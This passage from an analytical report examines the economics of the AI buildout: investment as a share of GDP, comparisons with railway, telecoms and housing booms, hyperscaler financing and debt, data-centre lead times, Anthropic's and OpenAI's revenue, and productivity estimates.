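Developers pay for more compute with revenue or investors' money, and both come out of what the economy produces. The three views differ on how much of that output AI investment could take and how soon it would reach that limit. Even today's share is uncertain. Published figures range from under 1 per cent to more than 5 per cent of US GDP, mainly because they count different things.

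### Measuring the share

The lowest figure rests largely on official statistics. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI-related data-centre construction, computing hardware and networking equipment accounted for about 0.8 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment to the present and attributes everything above it to AI. This method underestimates AI investment if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI.

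Figures from company accounts are higher. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) puts hyperscaler capex at 0.3 per cent of US GDP in 2019 and 1.4 per cent in 2025. Analysts' average forecast is about 3 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029. Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, counts everything these companies build, including data centres abroad and projects unrelated to AI.

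Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct for both. It subtracts what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then has gone into AI. It also adds private and foreign companies, and uses announced projects to estimate where the money is spent. By this method, the August consensus of $794 billion for hyperscaler capex in 2026 overstated AI investment in the United States by about $200 billion and understated global AI investment by about the same amount. In November the bank forecast that spending on AI hardware and intellectual property would reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, or nearly 4 per cent of US GDP. This is higher than its earlier figure for 2027 partly because it is a year-end rate and spending is rising fast during the year.

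Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, bases his estimate of AI investment on the data centres that developers plan to build. In September, his paper *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) projected that US investment would average 3.6 per cent of GDP from 2025 to 2032. A revision in October lowered this to 3.2 per cent, or about $9 trillion over the period, according to The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet*.

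The largest figure includes investment in all software and information-processing equipment. The investment bank Jefferies puts this at 5.35 per cent of US GDP in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?*. The previous record was 4.46 per cent, in December 2000, when almost none of it was AI. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* gives 3.5 per cent for a similar but narrower category, and more than two thirds of that is software.

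| What the figure counts | Share of GDP | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres in the US, mainly from official statistics | 0.8% | First quarter of 2026 |
| AI investment in the US, from company accounts | 1.8%, 2.5%, 2.8% | 2026, 2027, 2028 |
| All capex by US hyperscalers, at home and abroad | 1.4%, then about 3% | 2025, then each year from 2027 to 2029 |
| Planned US data centres and their power supply | 3.2% | Average for 2025–2032 |
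| AI hardware and intellectual property | Nearly 4% | Annual rate at the end of 2027 |
| All US software and information-processing equipment | 5.35% | September 2026 |
| AI investment worldwide, as a share of gross world product | 0.9%, 1.3%, 1.4% | 2026, 2027, 2028 |

AI's contribution to GDP is much smaller than these ratios because the United States imports most of the equipment and GDP excludes imports. However, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, that capex increasingly understates spending on AI infrastructure because hyperscalers lease a growing part of their data-centre capacity instead of building it.

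The world figure is the right comparison for the cost projections, and it is consistent with the assumption behind them that AI investment now takes about 1 per cent of output. The US figures matter for finance because most of the companies and many of their lenders are American.

### Earlier investment booms

At 3 per cent of GDP, hyperscaler capex would be between the peaks of the last two big American investment booms. Slok puts the telecoms peak at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000 and the housing peak at 6.6 per cent in 2005. Telecoms companies had built networks before they had the paying customers to use them, and the collapse in investment set off a mild recession. Housing investment fell from 6.2 per cent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 per cent at the end of 2008 as mortgage loans went bad, and the recession was severe. AI capex is also rising faster than investment did in either boom, by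 about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 points in housing's fastest years. Slok worries that it could fall as quickly.

American railway building averaged 2.2 per cent of GDP between 1870 and 1890, according to figures from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper cited in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) recounts how the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than a hundred railways and began a five-year depression. Since the average covers the crash and the depression, investors must have returned in large numbers afterwards. Britain's railway boom peaked higher, at roughly 7 per cent of national income in 1847. Its investors had bought shares for a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which many struggled to pay during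 that year's financial crisis.

Van Nieuwerburgh calls the AI buildout larger relative to the economy than any earlier American infrastructure boom, which is true of the yearly average but not of the total. Eight years of the AI buildout at 3.2 per cent of output add up to 26 per cent of one year's output, while twenty years of an earlier boom at 2.2 per cent add up to 44 per cent.

Governments can spend more than investors because they don't need a financial return. Building the interstate highways took 1.1 per cent of US GDP a year from 1956 to 1973. The whole Manhattan Project, which Carey used as a benchmark, cost only about 1 per cent of a single year's GDP, spread over several years. Apollo's *How Much Is $646 Billion?* puts US defence spending in 2025 at $917 billion, which is roughly 3 per cent of GDP. Governments have taken far larger shares in major wars. These cases show how much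 of its output an economy can devote to a government priority, but they are poor evidence of what shareholders and lenders would tolerate. They would become relevant if a government decided to pay for AI itself.

Chips also lose their value much sooner than railways, roads or houses. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing equipment and the rest on buildings and power. If AI investment settled at 3 per cent of GDP, buyers would spend 2 per cent of GDP on equipment each year. If that equipment lasted five years, all of this spending would eventually go on replacing old machines with faster ones. A railway network that cost as much as five years of equipment, or 10 per cent of GDP, and lasted forty years would need only 0.25 per cent of GDP a year for replacement.

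Investors in chips therefore have only a few years to earn their money back, and a crash would leave less for later users. Lenders should also be more cautious about chips than about houses, which suggests a lower ceiling than housing's 6.6 per cent. But a glut of chips would clear sooner than a glut of houses, and most of today's buyers are very profitable companies.

If AI capex could nevertheless reach the level of the housing boom, it could slightly more than double from the 3 per cent expected for 2027. At the hyperscalers' recent growth of 1.7-fold a year, that would take just over a year and a half. AI capex would reach that limit around 2029, about two years before AI investment could reach a tenth of world output at the same pace.

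Judging by past technology booms, AI investment has poor odds of growing without a crash. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four of some 200 booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. As in the booms that failed, investors can buy shares in companies that do only AI, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for construction. Unlike in those booms, customers already pay for the data centres now in service. Booms of very different sizes have failed, so the study is little help in estimating the level at which AI investment might stop.

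### Competition for investment

Well before AI investment reached a tenth of US GDP, it would have to draw money and workers from most other kinds of investment. In a June 2026 paper summarised in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, Wachter and Wachter expect the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19 per cent of all US private fixed investment. That implies total private fixed investment of about $5.7 trillion, or a sixth of GDP. AI capex of 10 per cent of GDP would therefore equal three fifths of all US private fixed investment. Other investment would have to shrink drastically, unless Americans saved much more or borrowed much more from abroad.

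AI investment may already be displacing other investment on a small scale. The yearly value of data-centre construction has risen by $48 billion since 2024, to $85 billion, while that of new houses and apartments has fallen by $29 billion, according to IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026). The timing alone doesn't prove that data centres displaced housing, because mortgage rates and other factors also affect homebuilding.

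### Cash flow and debt

Finance is already a tighter constraint than the economy's total output. Until 2025 the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. The Irish Times puts combined capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $97 billion in 2020, or 38 per cent of their operating cash flow. By 2025 it was $416 billion, or 69 per cent. On the companies' forecasts, it would reach $801 billion in 2026, or 113 per cent, which is $93 billion more than their cash flow. Alphabet and Microsoft would still spend slightly less than their cash flow, but Amazon would spend 36 per cent more and Oracle 138 per cent more.

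These figures imply that operating cash flow grew by about 19 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 17 per cent in 2026. The table uses an assumed growth rate of 18 per cent for later years and shows two paths for capex. In the first, capex grows as Goldman Sachs strategists expected in September, by 54 per cent in 2027 and 12 per cent in 2028, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. In the second, it continues to grow at its recent 1.7-fold pace.

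| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 708 | 835 | 986 |
| Capex if growth slows | 801 | 1,234 | 1,382 |
| Gap to finance | 93 | 398 | 396 |
| Capex at 1.7-fold growth | 801 | 1,362 | 2,315 |
| Gap to finance | 93 | 526 | 1,329 |

On the slower path, the companies would need about $400 billion of outside money in each of the next two years. At the recent pace they would need $1.3 trillion in 2028 alone. For comparison, all lending by US banks grew by around $700 billion in 2025, according to Apollo. The companies would actually need more than these amounts because they also pay dividends, but AI revenue could reduce the need by making their cash flow grow faster.

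The hyperscalers could probably borrow enough for the slower path. In mid-2026 they had about $770 billion of debt, as measured by the rating agency Moody's, so two years on that path would roughly double the total. Moody's expects that most of them can absorb more debt, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. But like the British railway shareholders, they have promised much of the money in advance. In mid-2026 they also had $2.8 trillion of commitments that the debt figure mostly leaves out, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

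The leases are part of a shift towards arrangements in which someone else owns the data centre. Typically, a property developer or infrastructure fund sets up a company to own the site, and that company borrows from banks or private lenders. A hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent repays the loan. This raises more money because pension funds, insurers and other investors can invest in the buildings without buying shares in a technology company. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the risk remains and becomes harder to see. If the owners put up 20 per cent of the cost and borrow the rest, a 20 per cent fall in the site's value wipes out their stake. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* quotes him as saying that financial distress is not imminent.

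In May 2026, AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default) and 87 per cent of venture capital, according to Slok's figures in crypto.news' *AI is no longer just an equity story*. AI's share of new bonds can't keep doubling, so continued rapid growth has to come from a larger bond market or other lenders.

Lenders have become more cautious over the year. In January, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, judged the risks to financial stability moderate in its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026). By October, the Swiss bank UBS was reporting weaker demand for technology companies' bonds, according to The Tribune. In November, Jefferies found that the extra interest investors demanded on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, compared with safe bonds, was higher than before October. The price of insurance against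 a default by Oracle or CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, had jumped. Jefferies concluded that the investment cycle might end sooner than most people expected.

The weakest borrowers are companies like CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, and they are too small to end the boom by themselves. UBS estimates that they account for about 8 per cent of AI capex, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80 per cent (Asianet Newsable, *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*). UBS therefore thinks delays and mergers are more likely than a general collapse. A wave of neocloud failures could still raise borrowing costs for everyone else.

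### Construction times

Larger projects also take longer to turn money into computing power, as Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025. They compared how much a laboratory invests in compute with the lead time, the wait between planning a project and using the result.

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
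| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to build time. Edelman and Ho expect this to slow spending because investors want to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for a much larger one, and longer builds delay that evidence. Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024 met with disbelief. Investors who scale up in smaller steps lose far less if the returns disappoint.

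OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. In their estimate, the delay reaches about five years because waits accumulate over several rounds of investment. Adding only one year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two such increases. They acknowledge that the effect on lead times could be half as large as they estimate, and that builders can sometimes move much faster. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

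Spending has not slowed since they wrote. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which is faster growth than the trend they started from. Companies also hold $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun, which shows that they no longer wait for one set of data centres to pay off before committing to the next. Overlapping projects avoids much of the delay, but it leaves companies with far more unfinished construction if demand is lower than expected.

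Companies can overlap their investment decisions, but construction still takes time. A chip factory whose planning starts at the end of 2026 would probably not produce much before 2031, so factories already running or under construction will supply most of the chips for 2028. Memory chips and power cause further delays. Moody's reports that buyers have already reserved almost all of the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory for AI systems, and that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe.

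When supply can't expand, extra money mostly raises prices. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81 per cent in 2027, partly because memory is getting more expensive, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*. If spending on servers rose 60 per cent and their prices rose 20 per cent, buyers would get only 33 per cent more servers. AI's share of output could therefore keep rising quickly for a while after growth in compute starts to slow.

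### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Most analysts expect capex growth to slow in 2027 and again, sharply, in 2028. The Goldman strategists' figures are 54 per cent growth in 2027 and 12 per cent in 2028, after about 100 per cent in 2026. In November, UBS forecast that AI capex would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2027 (up 40 per cent) and $1.5 trillion in 2028 (up 7 per cent). Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast of roughly $2 trillion for hyperscalers' capex in 2030, twice its figure for 2026, or growth of about 19 per cent a year. At that rate, capex would still grow faster than the economy, but would take decades to rise from 1 to 10 per cent of world output.

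These forecasts mainly reflect investors' expectations, and they have repeatedly been too low. In February 2026, Apollo (2026) reported a consensus forecast of $646 billion for that year's capex at the five big hyperscalers. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh expected the same companies to spend more than $800 billion, about a quarter more. TrendForce, a research firm that follows nine American and Chinese cloud companies, raised its forecast of their capex growth in 2027 from 50 per cent to 60 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In August, Goldman Sachs strategists called the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative".

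The forecasts for 2028 deserve even less trust. In July, UBS expected hyperscaler capex to grow 25 per cent in 2027 and 6 per cent in 2028, according to Jennifer Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Four months later, it forecast that AI capex would grow 40 per cent in 2027 but still only 7 per cent in 2028. The two forecasts may not cover the same companies, but analysts seem to raise their forecasts for the coming year as companies announce their plans, and to assume that growth will fade after that.

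The case for a slowdown in investment is stronger now than when earlier forecasts proved too low, because capex has passed operating cash flow and borrowing has become more expensive. In August, Goldman's indicators of demand, which include memory and chip rental prices, were near their highest levels since 2022, but the bond market weakened afterwards. UBS says it would reconsider its forecasts if AI laboratories' revenue growth slowed sharply, if larger investments stopped producing matching gains in capability, or if better algorithms greatly reduced AI's need for compute. The last of these would reduce spending without necessarily slowing AI progress.

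If capex grows 40 to 60 per cent in 2027 and price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing power the industry buys will grow 2.1- to 2.4-fold, slightly less than the recent 2.5-fold. If capex then grows 7 to 12 per cent in 2028, purchases of computing power would grow only 1.6- to 1.7-fold. If expensive memory slowed the improvement in price-performance to 1.3-fold a year, they would grow 1.8- to 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.4- to 1.5-fold in 2028. Growth in computing power could therefore begin to slow sharply in 2028, with AI investment at only 1.4 per cent of world output.

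## Whether revenue and productivity are keeping up with spending

Forecasts of a slowdown in 2028 will be wrong if AI starts to earn enough to pay for its own expansion. Growing sales can keep the economic feedback loop running for some years, but they don't prove that AI is raising total output, which it must eventually do for the loop to continue. If a law firm pays Anthropic $1 million and the firm's sales and other costs stay the same, Anthropic's revenue rises by $1 million, the firm's profit falls by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change.

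### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to its amended prospectus (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. OpenAI declined to comment.

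| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% (company filing) | Nearly 50% (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue, autumn 2026 | $81 billion (company filing) | Close to $50 billion at the end of September (finance chief); the same at the end of November (unnamed sources) |

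The last row gives run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it has earned so far. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, less than half of the $81 billion run rate that Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports from its November filing. Companies also choose how to calculate their run rates. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Its figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the drop to a change in accounting. The sum of the two companies' latest run rates, $131 billion, is therefore only a rough total.

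Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and its filing warns that growth may slow further. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, largely because customers were unimpressed by its newest model, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). This left revenue nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal target. When the news broke in early December, technology shares fell in several countries because OpenAI is a major customer of Nvidia and Oracle. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* notes that the shortfall doesn't show that chip orders have fallen.

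Even so, the two companies' revenue has grown much faster than capex. Together they earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, between five and six times as much as a year earlier, while capex at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose 84 per cent. The two companies' revenue rose from about 4 per cent of that capex to about 13 per cent. The comparison leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI in their own products, and it counts spending on data centres that aren't yet open.

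### Who pays for the compute

Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its compute costs, including compute for research. In the first nine months of 2026, its compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57 per cent of revenue, compared with about 1.7 times revenue in the same months of 2025.

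*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. The nine-month figures imply that this fell to about $1.72 in the third. Anthropic had run short of computing power and bought more under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Compute should become cheaper for Anthropic as long-term capacity opens, but price cuts are harder to reverse when competitors are making them too.

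OpenAI still depends on investors to cover its running costs. Its adjusted operating margin was −109 per cent in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

Both companies have promised to buy far more compute than they can pay for at their present revenue. Anthropic's commitments total $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). Payments would therefore average about $116 billion a year from the end of the first year to the end of 2030.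 If compute continued to take 57 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, two and a half times its latest run rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also concludes that Anthropic needs revenue in the hundreds of billions.

OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that would require about $330 billion in annual revenue on the same assumption, six to seven times its current revenue. For now, both companies can draw on savings. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering in November, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. But Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was only about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, so most of the money for expansion still comes from investors who expect larger profits later.

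### How much revenue $1 trillion of capex requires

The revenue needed to justify an investment in data centres depends on how long the chips last, what return investors want, and how much of a developer's revenue goes on compute. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that AI equipment lasts four years and that investors want 15 per cent a year after inflation. The yearly payment that returns an investor's money over n years with a return of r is

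payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Suppose that two thirds of $1 trillion goes on equipment, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, and the rest on buildings and power that last 20 years. At a 15 per cent return, the equipment has to bring in $234 billion a year and the buildings and power $53 billion. Running the data centres costs about $24 billion more, on Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt site. The owners therefore need about $310 billion a year from whoever uses the chips. If the users are AI developers that spend 57 per cent of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did, their customers have to pay them

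$310 billion / 0.57 ≈ $545 billion a year

The table shows how this changes with the life of the equipment and the return.

| Life of equipment | Yearly revenue needed at a 10% return | Yearly revenue needed at a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $785 billion | $855 billion |
| 4 years | $480 billion | $545 billion |
| 6 years | $380 billion | $445 billion |

The life of the chips matters more than the return, but developers' margins matter too. If competition forced developers to spend 75 per cent of their revenue on compute, $415 billion of revenue would cover the same $310 billion bill but leave much less for staff and profit.

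A single year's capex of $1 trillion needs $545 billion of revenue a year, about four times the present run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But today's customers are using data centres that companies paid for earlier. By Wachter and Wachter's count, the five big hyperscalers spent $607 billion in 2024 and 2025. Without the AI boom, they might have kept spending $155 billion a year, as in 2022, which leaves about $300 billion for AI. Smaller cloud companies and xAI add $55 billion, for a total of about $355 billion. On the central assumptions, that investment needs $190 billion of revenue a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI already bring in about two thirds of that revenue. Since other companies also earn money from AI, revenue has roughly kept up with the investment made before 2026.

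Revenue will have a much harder time keeping up with the spending of 2026 and 2027. On Wachter and Wachter's forecasts, the hyperscalers will spend $1.5 trillion more over those two years than they would have at the 2022 rate. Together with the earlier spending, that would require just over $1 trillion of AI revenue a year. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their combined two-thirds share of the total, revenue would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to reach that level by the end of 2028, or about 1.7-fold a year to reach it by the end of 2029. Revenue has recently grown faster than that, but OpenAI's two flat months show that growth can stop when a new model disappoints.

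### What customers get for their money

More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year before. The company's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900 per cent, so they were spending roughly nine times as much. This growth suggests that customers find the product useful.

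Revenue from AI doesn't show how much the companies buying it gain. Some of their spending pays for trials, and companies may buy AI because they are afraid of falling behind. Their profits are an imperfect measure too. If every law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, competition may halve the price of a contract, so clients benefit while the firms' profits stay the same despite a real gain in productivity. A firm that used AI to win clients from a rival could report higher profits even if the two firms together produced no more than before.

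Anthropic, which is also one of the heaviest users of its own models, says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. Its yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million while its staff grew by about 170 per cent. Neither figure measures productivity well. The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much additional useful software the company produces, and revenue per employee rose mainly because customers wanted a service that runs on expensive chips. A better test would compare similar teams with and without AI, and measure output by finished products that people use, not by lines of code.

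Economists measure productivity across the whole economy in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and it rises when workers get more equipment, even if they use it no better. Total factor productivity is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined, so it better indicates whether a technology has made the economy more efficient.

In a commentary on Advisor Perspectives, the investment firm AllianceBernstein cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and says recent US productivity gains have been "mostly labor-related rather than economy-wide". This presumably means that output per hour has improved more than total factor productivity. The gains are also smaller than those from information technology in the 1990s. The estimates AllianceBernstein collected of how much AI will add to growth range from 0 to 3.5 per cent and average about 1 per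 cent.

### Why data centres raise GDP before anyone uses them

GDP includes investment, so building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the data centre ever earns revenue. Wachter and Wachter cite a calculation by Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth in US GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 percentage points. That contribution is evidence that companies were building, but not that AI was raising revenue or productivity.

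The boost that AI spending gives to growth also fades unless spending keeps accelerating. If AI investment rises from 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in a year, it can add up to a percentage point to that year's growth, less the part spent on imported equipment. If it then stays at 2 per cent, it adds almost nothing to further growth. AllianceBernstein assumes AI capex adds 1.5 percentage points to US growth in 2026, and calculates that this contribution will roughly halve by 2030, even though it expects yearly spending to double to nearly $1.6 trillion. For AI's total contribution to growth to stay the same, productivity gains would have to make up the difference.

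### What investment implies about expected growth

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the investment to make sense. They assume that the last dollar companies invest has zero net present value, meaning it earns exactly the return investors require. This assumption is cautious because an investment that companies expect to be very profitable would imply an even larger rise in productivity.

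In their model, the best amount of capital for the AI sector is proportional to its productivity. If productivity doubles, companies want twice as much equipment. The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and they only replaced it, they owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, counting forecasts. Some of this replaces old equipment and the rest enlarges the stock. If the stock grows by a factor of m at the start and companies then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years, total spending is

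620 × (m − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 × m) = 2,452

which gives m ≈ 2.7. The investment therefore makes sense if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive.

The AI sector produced about 3.1 per cent of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 per cent probability.

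| Further jumps in productivity | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5 per cent comes from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50 per cent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the upper end of the range depends on an assumption about future breakthroughs. The first estimate also relies on a forecast that capex will reach $1,090 billion in 2027. If capex instead stayed at its 2026 level of $755 billion, the same calculation would give a 2.4-fold productivity gain.

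The method measures what managers believe, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. A company that is too optimistic about AI invests as much as one whose optimism is justified, as the telecoms boom showed. If managers are too cautious, the method understates the gain. Competition can lead to overbuilding even when companies are right about the technology. If five companies each expect to win most of the market, they will together build several times what it needs. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. The implied gains ranged from twofold for Amazon to about sixfold for Oracle, so expectations remain high even after allowing for competition.

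The model assumes that the investment will pay off, so using its results as evidence that the feedback loop is running would be circular. But the results can be checked later against the AI sector's actual output, which the model predicts will reach about $2.3 trillion a year by the end of 2027, up from $870 billion before the boom.

### Estimates based on tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu gave a far smaller figure in 2024, estimating that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Economists base such estimates on the work AI can do rather than on what companies spend, multiplying the share of the economy's work they expect AI to take on by the saving on that work. If AI took on 5 per cent of all work and made it 15 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 per cent.

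Wachter and Wachter's lowest scenario is about eight times Acemoglu's figure, although only theirs includes output from additional equipment. The choice of tasks explains how the estimates could differ so much. With a cost saving of 15 per cent, AI would have to take on more than a third of all work to raise productivity by 5 per cent. If it took on only 5 per cent of work, it would have to do that work for free to produce the same gain.

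A task-based estimate depends less on investors' enthusiasm, but it requires a guess about which tasks AI will be able to do profitably. Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents could do much paid work. The growth in Anthropic's revenue suggests that companies have since found more tasks worth giving to AI, though it doesn't show how much they save on each. His estimate now looks low, but the productivity figures don't yet support a gain of 5 per cent.

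### Scaling as an investment strategy

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Servaas Storm (2025), an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the investment will fail whatever managers believe. He argues that larger models give diminishing returns because they match patterns without understanding the world, so they will stay too unreliable for important work. Storm expects customers to pay little for them and Chinese competitors to push prices down, while the cost of running the models rises faster than revenue. Developers would then have to borrow to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years. He also expects shortages of labour, materials and grid connections to delay the data centres.

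The prediction about costs has fared badly so far. Anthropic's compute bill fell from 170 per cent of its revenue to 57 per cent in the year after the latest figures available to Storm. Storm also exempts specialised tools, including those that write code, from the criticism and expects them to pay off without such enormous spending. But Hindustan Times reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. Customers seem to be paying for specialised uses of Claude, even though it is a general-purpose model of the kind Storm expects to fail.

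Other parts of the argument have held up better. Price cuts are already costing Anthropic revenue, and its compute costs rose faster than its sales in the third quarter. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 shows that a new model doesn't guarantee new sales. That is a serious risk for companies that have already promised to buy the chips for future models.

Storm's $5 trillion spending total for 2026 to 2030 averages $1 trillion a year. If equipment lasts four years, each year's spending requires $545 billion in revenue a year for four years, so by the fourth year AI companies would have to earn about $2.2 trillion annually. That is more than 4 per cent of what the world's employers pay in wages. If chips lasted only two years, the required revenue would level off sooner, because fewer generations of chips would have to be paid for at once, but it would still reach about the same amount. Revenue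 would have to double every year for four years to grow from the present $131 billion to $2.2 trillion.

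## Whether algorithmic progress depends on growing compute

If AI revenue grows too slowly to pay for ever more compute, further progress will have to come mainly from better algorithms. But developers found their past algorithmic improvements while their compute was multiplying, and that growth may have helped. Researchers need compute for the experiments that separate good ideas from bad ones. Some improvements also save a larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones, so they become more valuable as runs grow.

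### Compute as an input to research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal. This doesn't show how much progress would slow if the company had fewer chips, because many of its experiments may have had little value.

How a company divides its research budget roughly indicates how much its research depends on compute. If the company spends well, the last dollar for compute adds as much research as the last dollar for staff. Compute's share of the budget then equals the elasticity of research with respect to compute.

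Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use this rule to explain five decades of AI research. Pay accounts for about 80 per cent of value added in the American research and development industry, and they attribute the other 20 per cent to computing. US computing power has doubled about every two years. With an elasticity of 0.2, that growth alone would double research output every ten years, and the numbers of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years. The match is impressive because they took the 0.2 from payroll data instead of fitting it to the research record.

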